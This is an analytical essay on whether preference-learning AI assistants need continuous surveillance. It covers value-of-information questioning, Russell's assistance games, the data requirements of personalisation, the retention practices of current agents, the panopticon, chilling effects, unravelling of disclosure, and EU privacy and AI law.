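The rule also determines how often the assistant should check. Ingrid loses 8 points from a wrong holiday and half a point from being asked a question, so asking is worthwhile once the stored answer has more than a 6.25% chance of being wrong. If her taste flips on average once in ten years, the chance reaches that level after about eight months. Her Easter bookings are a year apart, so the assistant should ask once before each one.

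Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and flights. In the flight task, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Agents using it asked more questions when more was at stake, but they could still ask too many. In one test where questions carried a heavy penalty, the agent scored −0.96, whereas asking none would have scored 0.

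*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on a simulated household robot that cooked meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The robot satisfied about half of these preferences, almost exactly as many as a robot that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. When it also saw examples of what other users liked, it satisfied between 56% and 59%. This is good evidence that most questions are unnecessary, though the simulated users answered from a fixed list, so the test did not include changing preferences or users getting tired of questions. Ordinary reasoning models did not discover the strategy themselves. In a separate question-answering test, they generally asked for less clarification when they put more effort into reasoning.

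### Acting while unsure

An assistant can also act sensibly while uncertain about what a person wants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to building machines that pursue fixed goals, because people can rarely specify their goals completely. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) instead proposes the *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share one reward function but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions and updates them as the two interact.

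Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls human behaviour the ultimate source of information about preferences. He defines behaviour broadly, to include requests, commands, permissions and even inaction, so relying on it is not a licence to watch people. An email from Ingrid asking for a lake counts as evidence, just as a year of her browsing does.

Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to leave her in control. Suppose it estimates that a booking has a 60% chance of being worth 4 points to her and a 40% chance of being worth −6. Making the booking without asking is worth 0 points on average. If the machine proposes the booking instead, she will accept only when she would gain, so the proposal is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points on average. A machine that was certain of her preferences would calculate no benefit from letting her refuse. Russell also reports that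 a machine that is uncertain about someone's preferences has no incentive to stop that person from switching it off, and that it will generally be "minimally invasive", meaning that it avoids changing things when their value to the person is uncertain.

These results concern how a machine should act while it is uncertain, and they don't require any particular amount of observation. They are less helpful on changing preferences. The simplest assistance game assumes that the person has one fixed reward function and knows what it is, and Russell leaves open whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. Until recently, the games were also too small to be practical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the approach to about 10^400 possible goals, whereas most earlier work had used around ten parameters or fewer.

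When mistakes are easy to undo, the assistant can act first and let the user correct it. In the question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their method needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could reject a bad answer. For Ingrid, the assistant could make a refundable booking. If there is a 30% chance that she will have to change it, and changing it takes one point of effort, the average effort is 0.3 points, which is less than the half point for a question. If cancelling takes 6 points, the average rises to 1.8 and the assistant should ask. Booking first only works if she looks at the booking before the refund deadline.

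The assistant could also offer the user a few options and let her choose. It would need hardly any record of her preferences, but she would have to spend time on a decision she had hoped to hand over. Keeping less data is probably worth her time when the choice is rare and important, but not when she is deciding what to have for lunch.

### The returns to more personal data

If an assistant asks people fewer questions, it has to predict more of their preferences, so it matters how much personal data good predictions require. Park and colleagues' digital twins used a single two-hour interview with each person. Their accuracy was halfway between that of guessing the most common answer and the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. However, interviews go out of date and help little with subjects they do not cover.

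Several recent studies varied how much of a user's history a language model received:

| Study | Effect of adding more history |
|---|---|
| *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) | Large gain from the first record, smaller gains after that |
| *LUNAR* (2026) | For the strongest models, the first record helped most; weaker models improved erratically or hardly at all |
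| *PersonaFactor* (2026) | Rapid gains from the first few items, then a plateau with occasional dips |
| *MoF* (2026) | On one task, the best results came from about 128 recent interactions |

All four studies found that extra history eventually adds little, though the point at which this happens evidently depends on the task. Extra history can even do harm. *PersonaFactor* suggests that irrelevant or competing preferences dilute the useful ones, and *MoF* suggests that older interactions may no longer reflect what the user wants. *Less Is Personal* (2026) therefore has the system decide whether a request needs any history and when to stop adding more.

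These results are weaker evidence about how much data a company must collect. A system that uses only one record may have picked it as the most relevant of thousands that someone had to store first. The studies also measured performance on fixed tasks, not how soon a system detected that someone's tastes had changed.

A more detailed profile may also fail to make a model more like the particular person. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) matched 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey with simulated respondents given the same background and values. For the two models they tested, the simulated answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answers of people with that profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. They warn that adding detail may make the simulated answers more predictable without capturing what is individual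 about the person.

### Preferences that form only in the choice

The objection is somewhat inconsistent. If preferences form only in the act of choosing, as Buchanan claimed, neither surveillance nor questions can reveal them beforehand. Surveillance might still help forecast the choice, but the objector would have to show that continuous records produce much better forecasts than a few well-chosen facts.

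A similar problem arises if Ingrid has a settled taste but has not discovered it yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who learns what she likes by trying things. She repeatedly asks for one of several options, and a robot decides whether to give her that one or another. The robot sees every request but not how much she enjoys the result.

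Suppose a city break is always worth 5 points to Ingrid, while lake holidays vary but average 7. Her first week at a lake is rainy and worth only 3, so she concludes that she prefers cities and keeps asking for them. An assistant that books whatever she requests most often will keep booking city breaks. It has a complete record of her requests, but nearly all of them support the wrong conclusion. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and a robot of this kind can get stuck on the worse option permanently.

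Their remedy is for the robot to keep trying each option, but less and less often. It will eventually settle on the best one, provided the person most often asks for whatever has been best so far. The robot can also learn from requests that reveal how the last attempt went. A person who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one does poorly alone, because she keeps abandoning good options after one disappointment. But when every result is simply good or bad, the robot can infer each result from her next request, and together they can do as well as the best possible learner. Ingrid's assistant could get similar information by asking how the lake was. Arranging another lake holiday would also help, but it would influence her too.

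### Where continuous observation helps most

The objector's best reply is that the alternatives are too burdensome for people. If an assistant tracked 200 of Ingrid's preferences, each flipping once in ten years, and rechecked each one every 13 months, she would have to answer three or four questions a week, plus questions about preferences that change faster. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that frequent questions frustrate users, and that questions about things like medical symptoms can themselves intrude on privacy.

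What people say also differs from what they do, as Dunning's experiment with charity daffodils showed. With a log of Ingrid's behaviour, an AI wouldn't have to rely on her account of herself.

Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, tested how well such a log can predict what a person will do next. They used a month of phone screenshots from 20 people, covering about 1,800 hours of use. For each person, they trained a model on the first two weeks and tested how well it predicted the next eight actions from the previous sixteen in the fourth week. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions scored 0.38 for similarity to what the person did. A general-purpose model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored 0.26 when it saw only the recent actions and 0.27 when it could also look up older ones.

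Training on an individual's behaviour clearly helped, but only 17% of the predictions largely matched what the person did, rising to 26% in the tenth of cases where the model was most confident. Some people were also more predictable than others, and one of the highest scores was for someone who used the phone almost entirely to fill in surveys. Even accurate predictions would not necessarily be a good guide to what people want. Shaikh and colleagues point out that a model of a habitual procrastinator might help them procrastinate.

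The case for observation is strongest when an assistant offers help without being asked. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, an assistant that watches a user's screen, decides when an offer of help would be welcome and learns from the user's reactions. Ten people used it for a week, and its F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. F1 is high only if an assistant notices most of the times when someone wants help and rarely interrupts at other times.

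In a separate test with four simulated users, the best version of Coco scored 0.48 on average after learning from feedback. The same model scored 0.39 when it instead received the exact user profile used to generate the correct answers. This counts against the view that a short profile is enough. But the profile worked better for one of the four users, and the version that learned from feedback offered help in 25% of the cases where none was needed, compared with 16% for the version given the profile.

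The week-long study does not show how much the constant watching contributed. Coco was already observing everything on the first day, when it made no helpful suggestions to six of the ten participants. It improved as it accumulated both their reactions and a longer record of their work, and the study did not compare it with a version that watched less. In the simulated test, removing the accumulated record lowered the best score from 0.48 to 0.39, which suggests the record was useful.

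Unprompted help is an exception to the rule that an assistant needs no more checks than it makes decisions. An assistant like Coco decides every minute whether to speak, and whether Ingrid would welcome an interruption can change from one minute to the next. Coco can't ask her without interrupting her. The exception covers only the work on her screen while she has the service switched on, so it doesn't justify a holiday assistant watching her all year.

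Continuous observation also doesn't require sending data to a company. The part of Coco that watches the screen ran on a single consumer graphics card, and the researchers collected only counts of participants' reactions and requests. But local processing has practical drawbacks. *LOCAL* (2026) notes that learning on a device competes with the user's own activity for computing power, and *From Volume to Value* (2026) proposes keeping only data relevant to preferences because a device lacks the memory to store everything.

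Keeping the data local affects who can see the record more than how much it contains. Coco passes parts of its memory to a second agent that carries out the work, so Ingrid's privacy would depend on where that agent runs. Shao and colleagues warn that others could use the same technology for surveillance and argue that any deployment should require consent that people can withdraw. An employer who owned Ingrid's laptop might be able to read a detailed account of her days even if the data never left the machine.

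## Evidence from AI assistants in use and from people who are watched

Coco was a research prototype that ten people tried for a week. Companies now sell assistants that work around the clock, and their own documents describe what those assistants collect.

### What current assistants collect and keep

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents", and the Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says they can connect to more than 4,000 apps. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, each Dot has its own computer, starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user and learns how that person likes to work. The user chooses which apps to connect and can pause the Dot at any time.

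An agent can run all the time without watching its user all the time. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot searches for apartments that suit the user's budget, which means watching property websites. In another, it detects that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, for which it needs a record of the purchase as well as the shop's current price. If Ingrid connected only her calendar, her Dot could work all night and collect little information about her holidays.

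Dots start from ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that this memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can switch it off, ask what it contains or tell it that something is out of date. To remove a fact completely, they have to find and delete every copy, because deleting a chat may leave a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat.

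Ordinary chats stay on OpenAI's systems until the user deletes them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says they are then permanently deleted within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal obligations and chats that no longer identify the user. In May 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. That obligation lasted until September.

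Other people may see the chats as well. OpenAI trains its models on personal users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* reports that people have read them. Anthropic keeps the data of users who do not opt out of training for five years instead of the standard 30 days, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026).

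Computer History, a ChatGPT feature for Macs released in August 2026, comes closer to continuous monitoring. The OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026) reports that it logs and summarises what a person does across applications and websites if the user turns it on. Tech Brew's *The AI privacy problem we’re opting into* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected that within six months a "descendant of ChatGPT" would be able to watch a user's computer all the time.

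Meta's rival agent, Muse, can read email, book travel and make unprompted suggestions. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users decide how much access Muse gets to each app, and can disconnect an app or tell Muse to forget something. They can also opt out of having their interactions used for training. Muse does not share conversations with Meta's advertising systems. The announcement gives no retention period. Meta promises a version, due later in 2026, that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta could technically access the data in the version it launched.

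Wearable devices can collect data wherever their owner goes. In an August 2025 disclosure, Meta says it continually collects data from its AI glasses while they are connected to its app. The data covers how the glasses perform, how people use them and the surroundings they operate in, and Meta keeps it for as long as it decides it needs to. The disclosure does not imply that the glasses film continuously. Other wearables do record all day to summarize the wearer's life, according to AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026).

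More people can now get these products. Meta began releasing Muse in the United States in September 2026, and most of its functions are free. OpenAI first limited personal Dots to its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, then extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Wider availability doesn't show how many people use the agents, or how many have let one read their email.

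The settings also protect only the person who controls them. ChatGPT can search years of a Mac user's text messages once that user agrees, but Sataua (2026) points out in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the people who wrote to her never agreed. If Ingrid's sister connects her messages, an assistant could learn that Ingrid dislikes cities by reading a complaint Ingrid sent her.

### What makes surveillance a panopticon

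Bentham described his panopticon in letters written in 1787. Prisoners would occupy cells around the edge of a circular building, and an inspector would sit in a lodge at the centre, hidden by blinds. The inspector could see into any cell, but no prisoner could tell whether he was looking or even there. One inspector could therefore keep order among many prisoners. Bentham thought the same plan would suit factories, hospitals and schools. He also wanted the public to be free to visit so that they could watch the inspector.

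Foucault argued in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) that a prisoner who might be watched at any moment starts to supervise himself, so surveillance is "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action". He saw the same technique in schools, barracks and workshops.

On this account, the objection to preference-serving AI is wrong to equate continuous monitoring with a panopticon. A company that read its workers' messages on a few random days a year could create one with hardly any observation. A step counter that records Ingrid every minute but shows the results only to her would not. Tracking preferences becomes panoptic when three conditions hold:

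1. People cannot tell when someone is observing them.
2. A central observer sees many people, who cannot see what the observer does.
3. The observer has power over the people it watches.

Current assistants partly meet the first condition. Ingrid would know which apps she had connected, and Meta gives Muse users a full list of what the agent has done and plans to do. That list covers the agent's actions, so it wouldn't show her when a person at the company looks at her data. ChatGPT shows some of the sources behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. People who appear in someone else's messages have even less chance of knowing.

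Most of these products meet the second condition because the data is stored on the company's computers. Meta keeps each Muse user's data on a separate virtual machine, which protects users from one another but does not by itself prevent Meta from accessing the data. Encryption with a key that only the user holds would stop the central observer from seeing most of the data, if it works as Meta describes.

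The third condition depends mainly on who provides the assistant. A customer who dislikes Muse can disconnect it, and Meta cannot imprison her. An employee has less freedom. Dots became available by default in companies' Enterprise workspaces on 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out, and OpenAI gives such workspaces a compliance tool for retrieving people's saved files. Software that is convenient at home could therefore be something close to a panopticon at work, where the person reading the record may also decide on promotions.

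### Whether people behave differently when watched

The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents about American surveillance leaked by Edward Snowden. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles before and after that month, using 32 months of data from January 2012. He chose the articles from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security had used to monitor social media. Views had been rising but then fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and the trend turned downwards. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable break.

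The study has no randomly chosen group of people who never heard the news, so something else might explain part of the drop. For example, interest in terrorism would probably have faded anyway after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. The comparison articles help less with this problem because the bombing would have affected them less.

A second study, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found a similar effect in different data. Marthews and Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. People rated each term for how likely it was to cause trouble with the US government and how embarrassing it would be. After the disclosures, Americans searched less for the terms that seemed likely to cause trouble. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms fell as well. Because the drop was linked to fear of trouble, a general loss of interest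 in terrorism is a less likely explanation.

Watching does not change all behaviour this much. In a meta-analysis of 70 samples, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found that electronic monitoring at work had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a weak one with stress (0.11). People seem to change their behaviour most when they expect a particular act to count against them, so an assistant's record of Ingrid's medical searches would probably be more distorted than its record of her lunches.

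Experiments have also begun to test whether it matters that the observer is an AI. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed an AI would assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor, apparently because they thought an AI would value analysis more. In earlier experiments by Schlund and Zitek (2024), people who thought an AI was monitoring them during a creative task came up with fewer ideas than those with a human monitor, and complained more about the monitoring.

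These experiments involved assessors and supervisors, whereas a personal assistant is supposed to serve the person it watches, so people may be more relaxed with it. But the results suggest that if people suspect the assistant reports to someone else, they could change how they behave and how they describe themselves.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn preferences by observation. Suppose Ingrid, who is worried about her drinking, is choosing between a book about alcohol and a thriller. In private, the book about alcohol is worth 3 points to her and the thriller 2, so by the choice formula that AI developers use, she picks the book about alcohol 73% of the time. If knowing that her choice is recorded makes that book worth 2 points less, she picks it only 27% of the time. An assistant that watches her will infer that she prefers thrillers. A thousand more observations would make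 its estimate of what she picks when watched more precise, but they wouldn't correct its mistake about what she prefers in private.

In that example her behaviour changes but her underlying wish stays the same, though the wish might change eventually. Somebody who avoids a subject for years may lose interest in it, or never find out that she would have liked it. None of these studies followed people's tastes long enough to test this, and in most experiments choosing something has only a small effect on how much people like it.

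### How surveillance could arrive by consent

AI Frontiers argues that people could end up under surveillance without anyone forcing them. They will first share their lives with assistants to get better help. An assistant that knows someone well could then vouch for that person to an employer, a landlord or a possible partner. People with good reports would show them, and those who refused would start to look suspicious.

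The mechanism is called *unravelling*, and the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described it in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five job applicants have reliability scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The employer cannot see the scores of applicants who stay silent, so it assumes each of them has the average score of the silent group. Each applicant discloses her score if it is above that average.

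| Round | Scores of silent applicants | Average | Who discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 70 and 90 |
| 2 | 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 10, 30 | 20 | 30 |

Only the applicant who scored 10 is still silent, and her silence now reveals her score as clearly as a report would. The others all chose to disclose, but not all of them benefited. Before anyone disclosed, the employer treated all five as 50s. The applicant who scored 30 is now treated as a 30, and she disclosed only because the employer would otherwise have treated her as a 20. The one who scored 50 is still treated as a 50 but has less privacy. It is therefore misleading to call the overall outcome voluntary, even though each disclosure was.

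Disclosure usually stops well before this point because it has a cost. Suppose a credible report costs each applicant the equivalent of 25 points. At first, only the applicant with 90 points gains enough to disclose. The average of the rest then drops to 40, so the applicant with 70 discloses too. The next average is 30, so the applicant with 50 would gain only 20 and stays silent, as do the two below. If AI cut the cost to 15, the applicant with 50 would also disclose, and if there were no cost, the process would run to the end. AI Frontiers predicts that AI will lower this cost and also reduce the other main obstacle, fake reports, by making them harder to produce. A report means little if the applicant can choose what the assistant sees.

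Some people also refuse to disclose on principle. If the applicant with 90 never discloses, the applicant with 70 still does, and then the one with 50. The three who stay silent, with 90, 30 and 10, average 43, so the applicant with 30 has no reason to disclose. The top applicant's refusal therefore protects the two lowest.

Employers may also fail to suspect that someone who withholds information is hiding something bad. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), people who were not told a score assumed it was better than undisclosed scores usually were, so those with poor scores could gain by withholding them.

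The evidence from existing schemes is mixed. AI Frontiers reports that over 21 million American drivers share driving data with insurers for discounts of up to 40%. The United States has more than 230 million licensed drivers, so fewer than one in ten have joined, even though sharing takes little effort and the data is hard to fake. Zhima Credit, a Chinese service that scores people who sign up, claims more than 700 million authenticated users and offers those with high scores benefits such as faster loan approval. Its size is better evidence that people will accept scoring for a reward, though it doesn't show how many users felt they had to sign up.

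Unravelling also happens only when everyone agrees which scores are better. Employers generally prefer reliable workers, but nobody has reason to suspect Ingrid for hiding whether she prefers lakes to cities. However, an assistant that reads her messages to learn her taste in holidays also collects material that could be used to judge her character.

### The case for sharing data willingly

Sharing data can save people money. A Dot cannot claim back $300 on a television it has no record of, and a careful driver who shares no data pays more for insurance. People share data for savings like these every day, and many would find it patronising to be told not to.

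*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* is an essay responding to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over domestic surveillance. It argues more broadly that AI will make it much cheaper to record, process and interpret information, and that many secrets will therefore become hard to keep regardless of what people choose to share. Society could respond by accepting what it learns, excluding people or pretending not to know. The writer, who is gay, thinks acceptance of gay people grew partly because more of them became visible, and wants society to become similarly comfortable with other harmless differences. The essay also recommends that others watch the people who run surveillance systems, much as Bentham wanted the public to inspect his inspector.

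The essay ends by suggesting that people might start behaving as if someone were watching them. This may be sensible advice for an individual, but Foucault thought the panopticon was meant to produce this behavior. A commenter objects that living this way is unhealthy, and that opinions people share proudly now could be taboo in 15 years. The second objection is hard to answer because nobody can withdraw a disclosure when attitudes change. The essay's own example, openness about being gay, also depends on acceptance, and the essay concedes that such openness is riskier in some other countries.

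### What the law prevents

AI Frontiers argues that privacy laws can stop companies and governments from watching people without consent, but cannot stop people from volunteering their data. European law, however, also restricts what the recipient may do with volunteered data.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, must collect it for a stated purpose and may take no more than that purpose requires. If the company relies on consent, withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it, and the person must be free to refuse, so regulators generally doubt that employees can validly consent to monitoring by their employer. People also have the right to see their data and, in many cases, to have it deleted. But they may also take a copy elsewhere, which would make it easier for Ingrid to hand her assistant's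 records to a landlord.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned several practices even when the person agrees to them. One is social scoring, whether by companies or governments. The ban applies when a score based on someone's behaviour or personality over time leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to the behaviour. A landlord who turned Ingrid away because her assistant rated her a poor friend would probably break it. Employers and schools also may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines for breaking these bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

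Narrower scoring remains legal. For example, an insurer can base the price of car insurance on how someone drives, and a lender can consider how someone repays debts. According to AI Frontiers, disclosure will probably spread from low-stakes uses like these. The two laws also do not prohibit an assistant that works all day on data its user has agreed to share. OpenAI extended its Dots to users across the European Economic Area on 2 December 2026.
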